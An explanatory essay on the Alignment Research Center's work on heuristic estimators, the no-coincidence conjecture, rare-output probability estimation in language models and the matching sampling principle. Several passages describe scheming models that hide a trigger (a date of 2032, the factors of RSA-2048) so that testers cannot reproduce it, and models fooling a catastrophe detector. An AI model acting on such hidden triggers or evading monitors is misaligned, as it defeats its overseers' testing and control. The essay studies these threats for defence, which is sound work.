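So they tried to define a good estimator by its actual errors rather than by G's estimates of those errors. The definition uses a known probability distribution over expressions Y and a predictor X that is easy to compute. An estimator f is X-accurate if its error, Y − f(Y), multiplied by X, averages zero over the distribution. For example, if Y is 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and f returns 3b, then f has the right average and its error, 2a, is independent of its output. But the error is correlated with a, so f is not a-accurate, and adding 2a fixes it. In general, linear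 regression on a set of predictors gives an estimator that is accurate for all of them. This looked like a principled way to merge several arguments into one estimate.

The first test case was the average product of n jointly normal random variables with mean zero. A formula from 1918 calculates this average by splitting the variables into pairs in every possible way, multiplying the covariances of the pairs, and adding up the products. Four variables have 3 such pairings, but twenty have more than 654 million. Here, a heuristic argument is a sum of only some of these products. For example, if twenty variables are divided into five groups of four and paired only within the groups, a short formula covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings at once.

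Merging two partial sums by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating the required correlation is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns such a puzzle into two sets of pairings that have exactly as many pairings in common as the puzzle has solutions. This rules out an efficient way to merge by linear regression in general, unless something very unlikely is true about computation. They also conjectured that no efficient, accurate merge of any kind exists.

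In some cases, an algorithm can do an approximate merge by drawing random pairings from one set, checking how many belong to the other, and using the estimated overlap in the regression. This provably works in a reasonable time as long as the partial sums are different enough from each other. If two enormous sets differ by only one pairing, the time can become exponential. The method's reliance on sampling is also a little awkward, although it samples pairings and not a network's behaviour.

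The second test case was the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of the products from every possible way of choosing one entry from each row and column. Different presumptions of independence give three estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. The regression that merges them is easy to compute here, but it can give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s has a permanent of 0. The row and column estimates are also 0, but the whole-matrix estimate is about 0.008, and the regression subtracts a multiple of it, which makes the merged estimate negative.

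For matrices without negative entries, a much more natural way to merge the estimates is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the whole-matrix estimate. In effect, this starts with the crudest estimate, then corrects it for the fact that the entries must come from different rows, and again for the columns. This sensible estimator fails the accuracy test, while the one that gives impossible answers passes, so the test is probably the wrong standard.

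Christiano and his coauthors thought the biggest limitation was that accuracy depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution. This matters for ARC because someone checking a particular network wants an estimate for that network, and it is unclear which distribution of networks to treat it as drawn from. They gave up on accuracy and wrote that they had no replacement that satisfied them.

The theorems in the paper are therefore mostly about obstacles. It is still only a hope that one more property, combined with the requirements about sums and proofs, would single out a reasonable G. The paper also has no settled way to handle cherry-picked arguments, such as one that computes all the positive terms in a long sum and none of the negative ones. It suggests penalising each argument for the computations it contains, an idea ARC calls surprise accounting. This would not stop cherry-picked arguments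 from distorting G's estimates, but it would favour short arguments over exhaustive calculation in a search for good arguments.

These theorems are relevant to neural networks, though none is about one, because all three of ARC's intended uses need G to combine many facts about a network without double counting them. Given no arguments, G should estimate a trained network's loss as if its weights were random, so the estimate would be high. Each good argument should then bring the estimate closer to the true loss. If G merges arguments badly, a high estimate on a new input might reflect a fault in G, which would make alarms unreliable.

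By the time the paper came out, ARC had changed its approach. It spent most of 2024 on what it calls activation modelling, building a statistical model of the numbers inside a network as it runs. The simplest version fits a bell curve to each layer's values in turn. ARC expected to need a far richer model, trained both to keep neighbouring layers consistent and to account for the behaviour in question. That model would itself be the explanation π. Researchers can at least try to build such a model, but the approach adds nothing to the paper's account of what makes an estimator good.

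### From a principle about coincidence to a conjecture

ARC's soundness conjecture from 2022, that no pattern in mathematics holds by sheer coincidence, was too vague to test without a specific estimator. In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers stated a similar idea, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He was trying to explain why mathematicians believe things they can't prove, such as that each digit appears equally often in π. If 11% of its digits were 3s, there ought to be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if it falls short of a proof.

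One strange pattern of this kind is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. When ARC published its conjecture, mathematicians could prove this only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, but they had a good heuristic explanation of why it should be true.

If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, Gowers's principle would imply only that there is a reason for the pattern, which might or might not apply to later digits. Ordinary induction would predict that the pattern continues.

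ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough that it could be proved or disproved. It first tried counting triangles in random graphs, where the principle turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. It then considered circuits that always output 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output, so there is no coincidence to explain. A verifier could also ignore the explanation and try a few inputs instead.

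The final version, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, uses reversible circuits, in which no gate ever sends two different inputs to the same output. The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, a verifier, which receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π, runs in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two requirements:

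- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Property P is outrageous because it has so many chances to fail. Of the inputs, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros. If C scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them did would be about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

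For n = 20, the circuit has 60 wires. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in twenty zeros, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that does too, so we should expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is 1 in a number with more than 455,000 digits. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates each, and the number of such circuits for n = 20 has fewer than 70,000 digits. So if chance were all that mattered, we should not expect any of them to have property P.

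But some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an ending of n zeros into n ones, so it never produces a hit. This is not a coincidence, because the circuit's structure explains it. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that the structure is short enough to write down.

The calculation assumes that random reversible circuits behave much like random permutations. ARC treats this as a conjecture too, but other researchers have studied it, for example in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025). In work on disguising how programs function, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues rely on a related assumption, which builds on an earlier conjecture by Gowers. The choice of gates matters because, as a commenter pointed out, circuits made only of Toffoli gates, a common reversible gate, always map all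 zeros to all zeros. None of them has property P, so the conjecture becomes trivial. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by choosing each gate at random from all 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

### What the verifier may get wrong

The verifier may accept circuits that don't have property P, so it is not a proof checker. Sometimes it can hardly avoid this. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different cases then matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of a hit, so the probability of no hits is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this type will have property P, but no further structure distinguishes them from the rest. The verifier therefore has to accept based on the untouched bits alone, and it will be wrong more often than not.

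This tolerance makes the conjecture believable. NP is the class of problems where a short certificate can confirm every "yes" answer, and coNP is the class where one can confirm every "no". Most computer scientists think the two classes differ. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is among the hardest problems in coNP. To show this, ARC takes any ordinary circuit and builds a reversible one that leaves its last n bits unchanged when the original would output 1 and flips them when the original would output 0. The new circuit has property P exactly when the original never outputs 1 (ARC's footnote states this the wrong way round). If the conjecture required V to be right about 100% of circuits instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also believes is false.

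With the 99% requirement, V only has to notice that a circuit doesn't look random in some way that might produce property P. For example, it could accept any circuit with unusual proportions of gates. When a commenter asked why ARC chose 99%, an ARC researcher replied that the number was a somewhat lazy way of avoiding details. The researcher suspected that the conjecture would still hold if V could make mistakes on only an exponentially small fraction of circuits.

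### What it would mean for ARC

ARC said its belief in the conjecture at least partly supported its belief in its whole agenda. A trained network's low loss is surprising in the same way as property P, since a network with random weights would do far worse. If surprising facts always have compact explanations, the low loss should have one that ARC can look for. ARC said a refutation might lead it to give up on explaining networks in its sense and change research direction, unless the conjecture failed because of a quirk in its wording.

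If the conjecture is true, a working verifier would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments, but ARC would still be far from what it needs. The conjecture is only that π exists, and does not provide a way to find one for a large network. V outputs only yes or no, whereas G must return numbers. ARC also acknowledges in a footnote that V might accept a π that does not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. Even if true, the conjecture would then be of little use for anomaly detection, which depends on π capturing the reason for a behaviour.

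These circuits also differ from trained networks. Property P concerns every input of a certain kind, and trying a few of them reveals almost nothing, whereas a trained network's low loss is an average. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a version for transformers in which the surprising property is low average loss, and argued that testing a few inputs would not settle it. That seems doubtful, because sampling estimates an average well, and this sort of shortcut had already ruined one of ARC's earlier attempts. The reversible-circuit version avoids the shortcut, but it concerns something nobody trains a network to do.

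Another commenter asked whether "the network has memorised a compressed table of its training data" would count as an explanation. ARC more or less said yes. If a network has learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", the explanation will contain that fact too. The commenter replied that the hard part of alignment was recognising catastrophic outputs and anticipating inputs unlike anything in the data, not modelling a network's activations. The conjecture helps with neither of those problems. At most, it supports ARC's assumption that there is something to find inside the network.

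### Objections and attempts to settle it

The most persistent objection was that some statements are true without any explanation shorter than checking them. One critic cited computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that running a simple program is often the quickest way to find out what it does. For example, a program might stop after exactly 100 steps, and there might be no explanation for this beyond the run itself.

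Hilton replied that such cases aren't surprising enough. Ten bits can specify about a thousand programs. If 1% of programs have some property by chance, about ten of the thousand will have it, and ARC doesn't claim that there is a reason for those ten. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is too unlikely to occur by chance in any of the candidates. ARC therefore chose a property whose probability, e^(−2ⁿ), is so small that even among so many circuits, none is likely to have it by chance.

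This deals with the simple programs but not with a stronger form of the objection, based on Gödel's speed-up theorem, that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC answered that a reason need not be a proof, and that the conjecture doesn't tie V to any proof system. The critic replied that any fixed method of judging heuristic arguments must have blind spots, and that these would look like coincidences. Neither side could show whether the blind spots include a circuit with property P, so the disagreement rests on intuition.

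ARC had a little evidence of its own. When a reader asked why a circuit drawn at random from all those with property P should have a short explanation, Neyman answered that ARC had tried this with small circuits and that the reason was immediately obvious from looking at them. He acknowledged that this left the question open for larger circuits. Larger circuits are the ones that matter, because the conjecture is about how the length of the explanation grows with circuit size.

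Neyman said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A page of notes on other versions of it, *refuting NCP*, says that the principle should not hold in general, but that it should hold, for dumb reasons, for many "squishy" systems (roughly, those that can be compressed).

The most substantial follow-up from outside ARC is *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which tries to replace the 99% with a figure as close to 100% as one likes, counting only circuits that lack property P. It gives the verifier a second test. A standard translation turns each circuit into another, which has property P unless the verifier wrongly accepted the original. The new verifier takes advice about both circuits and accepts only if both pass. Circuits with property P are still accepted, and some of those the original verifier wrongly accepted are now rejected.

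The argument needs the extra assumption that every round catches at least some fixed share of the remaining mistakes. If that share were a tenth, 22 rounds would cut an error rate of 1% to below 0.1%. The author finds the assumption quite reasonable but has not proved it. Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible and said that it would not much reduce his confidence in the original, though he didn't see why the assumption should hold. The author estimates that the limit on the verifier's running time grows exponentially as the permitted error rate shrinks. Neyman pointed out that if the limit grew much more slowly, the construction would give a verifier that never makes mistakes, which would prove that NP = coNP.

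The person who made the amplification argument leans towards thinking the conjecture false, but also shows why it would be hard to refute. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier of the required kind would exist, so refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ. That would settle P versus NP, a major open question in computer science. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because they may never rule out a circuit that has property P by chance. Even so, ARC thought it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared since, and ARC has not announced such a verifier.

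ARC does not appear to have continued its work on iterated estimation or the no-coincidence conjecture after 2025. It had stopped working directly on the conjecture some time before publishing it, and Neyman's next posts on ARC's blog were about matching the accuracy of sampling and about estimating averages of random products. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, still describes turning facts about a trained model into advice for an estimator. But ARC now builds that estimator around the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that with suitable advice an estimator can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. This gives ARC a test it can run on an actual estimator, which neither earlier line of work had provided.

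## Estimating the probability of rare outputs in language models

ARC first tested its ideas against rival methods on language models in 2024, before it adopted the matching sampling principle, and its own methods performed worse. The task was low probability estimation, which suits experiments better than ARC's other intended uses because the right answer is a number. In a small enough setting, researchers can find that number by brute force and use it to check the accuracy of methods that need less compute.

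### Three conditions, each one in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe detector C that returns 1 only when a model's output meets three independent conditions at once, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Developers would have to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to see one by sampling, which would take more than thirty years at a billion runs a second. If they know how C works, they can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply them. The estimate would be rough, because a million runs contain only one hit per condition on average, but it would take only three million runs.

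ARC worries that an output with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which would hardly matter if it stayed that rare, could become much more likely once a model meets inputs unlike those in testing. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to trigger the change early with newspaper articles that carry later dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies, such as an implausible president.

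### Training against the estimate

In ordinary adversarial training, a red team looks for inputs that make a model M misbehave, and developers train M to behave well on them. This doesn't address triggers the red team can't find. In ARC's version, the red team supplies a probability distribution D over inputs, and an estimator approximates the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D. Training adjusts D to raise this estimate while adjusting M to lower it.

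The distribution D can be useful even if nobody draws a catastrophic input from it. In Hilton's example, testers could randomise the president's name and any other details they are unsure of, so that some combination would convince the model. The estimator might then find three neurons that each detect one detail, and deduce that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. Developers could train that behaviour away without finding the convincing article.

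Running C on every output after deployment would be simpler, but C might be much slower than the model, since ARC imagines it as several AI systems carefully investigating each output. A model smarter than C might also fool it, a problem ARC hopes to handle with mechanistic anomaly detection.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a theoretical post from 2024, argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident. A model that sometimes chooses one deliberately should therefore have a much higher catastrophe rate than a harmless model, and the estimates would only have to be precise enough to tell the two apart.

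### The 2024 experiments

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on a very small scale. Gabriel Wu was visiting ARC at the time, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. In place of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event in which the model ranks one particular token (a word or piece of a word), such as "tree", as the most likely to come next.

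Wu and Hilton tested eight input distributions, all of which choose the token at each position independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters and another produces Python tokens ending in a colon. A third begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters, and a fourth strings English words together at random. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs. Sampling with that whole budget would produce an output of probability 10⁻⁹ in only about one of every 15,000 attempts.

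Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" exactly when its input starts with a token that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there. If the new distribution starts half of its inputs with that token, half the samples produce "tree". Each of those samples counts as 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁶, the true probability. Choosing the new distribution is the hard part. If it concentrates on a few of the inputs that trigger the output and neglects the rest, the neglected inputs get very large correction factors and the estimate becomes erratic.

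Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples the token at each position independently. It gives more probability to tokens that would raise the target token's logit (the score the model gives it), using gradients to approximate the effect of each possible token at each position. This misses interactions between tokens, such as when the target's logit is high only if the last two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from an algorithm for finding prompts that jailbreak a model.

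The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's approach. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to its internal values or logits, and use that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare event. They can give an estimate above zero without finding any input that produces the target output.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. If this gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it must shrink by five standard deviations for the target to have the highest logit. Under a normal distribution, the probability of that is about 3 in 10 million.

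Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence. It splits each activation recorded at the model's final hidden layer, just before the logits, into a part *a* along one chosen direction and a remainder *b*. It picks the split so that *a* and *b* are uncorrelated, treats them as independent, and combines every *a* with every *b*. Suppose the target needs an unusual *a* and an unusual *b*, each of which occurs once in 10,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each occurs six or seven times, but the two almost never occur together. Recombining the parts gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and about 43 of them have both, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁸. A sorting trick lets QLD count these without checking every pair.

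Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. (A footnote in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, inverts the ratio.) The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so they first passed each method's outputs through a fitted curve, axᶜ + b, which turns zeros into a positive constant.

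| Method | What it works on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | Inputs, one position at a time | Beat QLD; better than MHIS on smaller models |
| MHIS | Whole inputs | Beat QLD; better than ITGIS on larger models |
| QLD | Final hidden layer | Third |
| GLD | Gap between two logits | Fourth, barely ahead of a constant |
| Best constant guess | Nothing | Last; stands in for ordinary sampling |

The ranking is an average, and results varied a good deal between input distributions. The setting was also artificial. The inputs were made of independent tokens, unlike real text, and the output studied was a single token, which developers could simply block if it worried them. The dangerous behaviour ARC has in mind would unfold over many steps.

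### Work since 2024

Later work on the same benchmark casts some doubt on the ranking. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice. They designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score the raw estimates. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they never found an input that produced them. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The two parts it recombines are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and extreme activation values can distort the recombined samples.

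Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸, it might find the tenth of activations that come closest to producing the target, make slightly altered copies of them, find the closest tenth of those, and so on for eight rounds. The method beat all the 2024 methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model when the penalties for guessing too high and too low were roughly equal. QLD did better when the penalties for guessing too low were much heavier, because it mostly guessed too high. The best method therefore depends partly on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

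This is encouraging for work on activations, but less so for ARC's preference for deduction. The new method still samples, but it draws activations from a fitted distribution instead of drawing inputs. Its default version assumes that the distribution's coordinates are independent.

Other researchers have also used sampling to study more realistic behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when it receives the same prompt many times. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample from that version, and reweight the answers. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* measures how often altered versions of a model fail where failure is common, then extrapolates to where it is rare. ARC's later success with rare events was on random networks,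 in the 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and others.

### What ARC made of losing

When ARC published the theoretical post, it already knew that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. Its main defence was that importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is infeasible for a function like SHA-256, even though the probability is easy to estimate heuristically. This is a good argument about the worst case, but it doesn't explain why ARC's methods did worse than importance sampling on ordinary small transformers, where gradients were often enough to find the inputs.

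The experiment was also a weak test of reasoning from a network's structure. When someone at Hilton's talk asked why QLD counted as a white-box method, one that uses the model's internals, Hilton agreed that the division between white-box and black-box methods was somewhat arbitrary. QLD uses only the last hidden layer, while its supposedly black-box rivals use gradients computed through the whole network. QLD also starts from samples, so it isn't a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence about what a fully deductive method could do, and its advantage over ordinary sampling does just as little to support ARC's approach.

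However, ARC may have compared activation extrapolation against weak sampling methods. It acknowledged that more advanced sampling methods existed and might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS, but it hadn't tried them because it was more excited about activation extrapolation.

ARC hoped to do better than QLD with activation modelling, but it already knew of a serious flaw in modelling the layers one at a time. Suppose a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and its second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers match. The answers always match, but a layer-by-layer model that can't capture h treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that they match half the time. To avoid this error, the estimator has to account for both layers doing the same calculation, so it needs to analyse the whole network at once.

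In his 2025 talk, Hilton said that black-box methods were performing better but that he still had theoretical reasons to expect white-box methods to overtake them. The team had therefore returned to a simpler case, networks with random weights. A mechanistic algorithm has to find and exploit the large amount of structure in a trained model. Random networks have almost none, so ARC could look for good algorithms there, prove things about them, and add structure later.

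Moving to random networks was sensible because ARC can test the estimator alone on them, whereas the earlier experiment couldn't show whether the problem was the estimator or a missing explanation of the network. But the move also postponed the question that the 2024 experiments had raised, and Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown that mechanistic methods could match sampling on realistic transformers.

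### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and contributed some theory to the project, thought the paper was good but considered it a negative result for ARC's methods. In the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), written with ARC's support, he went on to question whether low probability estimation could work at all.

One problem is that correlations between properties of the inputs come from the world, and the model's weights may not reflect them. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If people who write unkind prompts also tend to write untrue ones, the real figure could be far higher. ARC answered that the estimator only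 has to use the information the model has. Matolcsi found that reasonable, but doubted that a model usually contains information about how often its dangerous behaviour will be triggered, and so thought the estimates would be of little use for predicting everyday misbehaviour.

An ARC researcher later conceded, in a reply to the series, that every realistic use would need facts learned from real data. The only exception ARC had come up with was estimating low probabilities for a formally defined distribution and catastrophe, which it did not find especially compelling. In 2026 another researcher, apparently Christiano after his return, replied more hopefully. ARC now wanted to learn roughly the same simple facts about the data that the model had learned, take them as given, and deduce the model's behaviour from them. It had not yet given this part of the plan much attention.

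Matolcsi thought the estimate was more promising as a training signal, where it would not have to match the real frequency of catastrophes. But the red team would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs that included a trigger nobody could identify, which sounded very hard. Hilton's randomised newspapers are a partial answer, if the testers randomise the right details. The estimator would also have to be very reliable, or training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

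A scheming model could choose a trigger that the red team is very unlikely to reproduce. In an example of Christiano's, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised, so it acts only once computers are powerful enough to find them. If the red team fills in random numbers of the right length, its chance of including the correct factors is below one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect method would then estimate only a minuscule risk. Matolcsi argued that such a small signal would be lost in the noise during training, which would probably leave the model's plan intact.

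The ARC researcher who replied named this as one of the three objections that worried them most, and wrote that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all three. ARC's idea is to let the red team define distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "inputs that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048". The trigger would be common under that distribution, and an estimator that works from structure might use the definition without knowing the factors. ARC would then no longer need to estimate a tiny probability, but it has no estimator that can do this. As a more modest reason to continue, the researcher wrote that a theory of heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if this application failed.

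Matolcsi mainly doubted that anyone could make such estimates for a capable model. For example, ChatGPT might be given ten random dictionary words and reply with at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". This could happen in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi thought it was clearly impossible to estimate the probability reliably. If ChatGPT could also search the web, the probability would depend on what it found there.

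ARC agrees that accurate estimates are infeasible in general and aims for ones that include whatever information went into making the model. Training used enough computing power to produce the dangerous behaviour, so ARC hopes that a parallel process using a similar amount could track how it arose. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what it would mean to have as much information as the training process about that hundred-word answer, and still couldn't explain it. The alternative was to extract the probability that a scheming model assigns to its trigger, but Matolcsi pointed out that this is more or less the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

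## The 2025 change of target: doing at least as well as sampling

In the spring of 2025 ARC reorganised its research around whether a method that reasons from a network's weights can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same computing time. The date comes from ARC's June 2026 overview, in which Winer describes about 15 months of rapid change. Hilton presented the idea publicly in a talk in autumn 2025, and Neyman set it out in full that November in *Competing with sampling*.

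Neyman wrote there that ARC had previously wanted mechanistic estimates of mathematical quantities but had no benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. Hilton described the same gap in his talk. ARC had made some progress in defining an explanation through formal criteria, such as how many "bits of surprise" it removes, but had always found it confusing to work out why any particular criterion was necessary. Under the new target, an explanation is whatever allows an estimator to do at least as well as sampling, which researchers can check with an experiment or a proof. Estimating a network's average output is also already close to estimating how often it causes a catastrophe.

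Doing at least as well as sampling is also a hard standard to meet. Christiano and his co-authors conceded in 2022 that no overlooked consideration can invalidate a sampling estimate, and in 2024 ARC's methods performed worse than a refined kind of sampling.

### The first statement

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle (MSP). Let M be an architecture, the fixed layout of a network, and let θ be the network's weights. Given an n-bit input x, the network outputs a number M(θ, x). In the catastrophe case, M includes the catastrophe detector, so the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The average output over all 2ⁿ inputs is μ, and the variance V measures how widely the outputs spread around μ.

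Averaging the outputs on m random inputs gives an estimate of μ with an expected squared error of V/m. ARC writes the number of runs as 1/ε², where ε is a tolerance, so the expected squared error is ε²V. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

The first version of the principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that G meets three requirements for every ε above zero:

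- **Time:** G(θ, π, ε) takes at most a fixed multiple of t/ε², where t is the time needed to run the network once.
- **Error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²V.
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The order matters because one estimator has to serve every network with the same architecture, so anything peculiar to a single network has to go into π. ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to learn π alongside θ, and partly because it thinks an object with much more structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence. The inputs are uniformly random bits, which is less restrictive than it looks because M can begin with a generative model that turns the bits into, say, pictures of animals.

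### Why reasoning might keep up

Neyman's argument starts from a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A crude heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. With 10,000 samples the typical error is 0.005, so sampling can barely detect the gap. If the outputs were 2¹⁰⁰ independent coin flips, their average would differ from 0.5 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A gap of 0.01 therefore can't be luck, and ARC infers that some structure produces it.

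Several gates may share inputs, as in the example with three AND gates, and π can include that fact. Or the output may depend only on the first ten bits. There are then 1,024 cases, and it is quite possible that 49% of them come out as 1 by chance. π then specifies which bits matter but doesn't contain the 49% figure, which has no explanation. G finds that figure by using its allotted time to go through the 1,024 cases.

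If G has time to check only 512 of the 1,024 outputs, it assumes that half of the rest are 1. If the outputs are treated as coin flips, G's expected squared error is 1/8,192, against 1/2,048 for sampling with the same number of runs. G's advantage is smallest at this budget. The example shows why ARC hopes only to match sampling in general, since understanding a network's structure helps only a little where its behaviour depends on random detail. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, because they have much more structure.

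ARC needs that larger advantage because matching sampling would be useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and the budget allows a billion runs. V is then also about 10⁻¹⁸, so the principle permits an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and an estimator that always returned zero would meet that standard. The hope for rare events therefore depends on a further assumption, outside the conjecture, that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will do far better where there is structure to use.

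ARC also thinks the principle should cover more sophisticated forms of sampling, such as importance sampling. Any such method is a computation that starts from random coin flips, so it can be treated as M, with the coin flips as x. The principle would then give a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as the sampling method in about the same time. The argument isn't quite complete, because the principle allows a different G for each architecture, and someone would have to find the right G for each sampling method.

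### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Neyman pointed out that this first version doesn't quite make sense. An explanation as long as θ has room for a single number, so π could just contain μ, and G could read and return it. G would then meet the limits on time and error even though π contained no information about the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same network. The input now has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and the output is M(θ, c, x). For each c, write μ(c) for the average output over x and V(c) for the variance over x. The explanation π still depends only on θ, while G receives θ, π, c and ε. The time limit and the requirement to be mechanistic stay the same, but the limit on the error becomes an average over random contexts:

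E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[V(c)]

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, and an explanation the size of a trillion-weight network could list only a tiny fraction of them. This is ARC's main version of the principle.

G only has to be accurate on average over c, because some contexts are too hard. For example, c could encode a program for the network to run on x. Since π can't depend on c, G would have no advice about that program. ARC thinks it unreasonable to expect a good estimate for the worst possible program.

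Programs also give the most general form of the principle, in which θ is any program, stopped after a million steps. A single G that could estimate every such program's average output, given a suitable π, would establish the principle for all architectures, because any network can be rewritten as a program. A more ambitious form drops θ and π and makes the program the random context c. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so as G's computing budget grows, its estimates must approach the right answer for all of them, even for programs with intricate structure, without being given an explanation of it. Neyman thought such an estimator would probably have to search for structure systematically.

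Neyman also showed that the tolerance ε is almost unnecessary. M can be replaced with a larger architecture that runs M on m inputs and averages the results. One run takes m times as long and the variance is m times smaller, so matching a single sample from the larger architecture is the same as matching m samples from M. ARC kept ε because it makes the comparison with sampling easier to see.

### Building the explanation during training

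Knowing that a good π exists is of little use to someone who can't find it. ARC therefore has another version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits s, which fixes the starting weights and the choice of training data, and returns the weights θ = T(s). The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm, Expl, which takes the same s, returns π = Expl(s), and needs at most a fixed multiple of the time T needs. G must then satisfy

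E[(G(T(s), Expl(s), c, ε) − μ(s, c))²] ≤ ε² · E[V(s, c)]

where μ(s, c) and V(s, c) are the mean and variance for the network that s produces, and the outer averages are over both s and c. ARC imagines Expl watching the training run and adding to π whenever training adds structure to θ. If that took as long as the training itself, it would double the cost, which Neyman called a small price for avoiding catastrophe. If T and Expl both have unlimited time, this version reduces to the main one.

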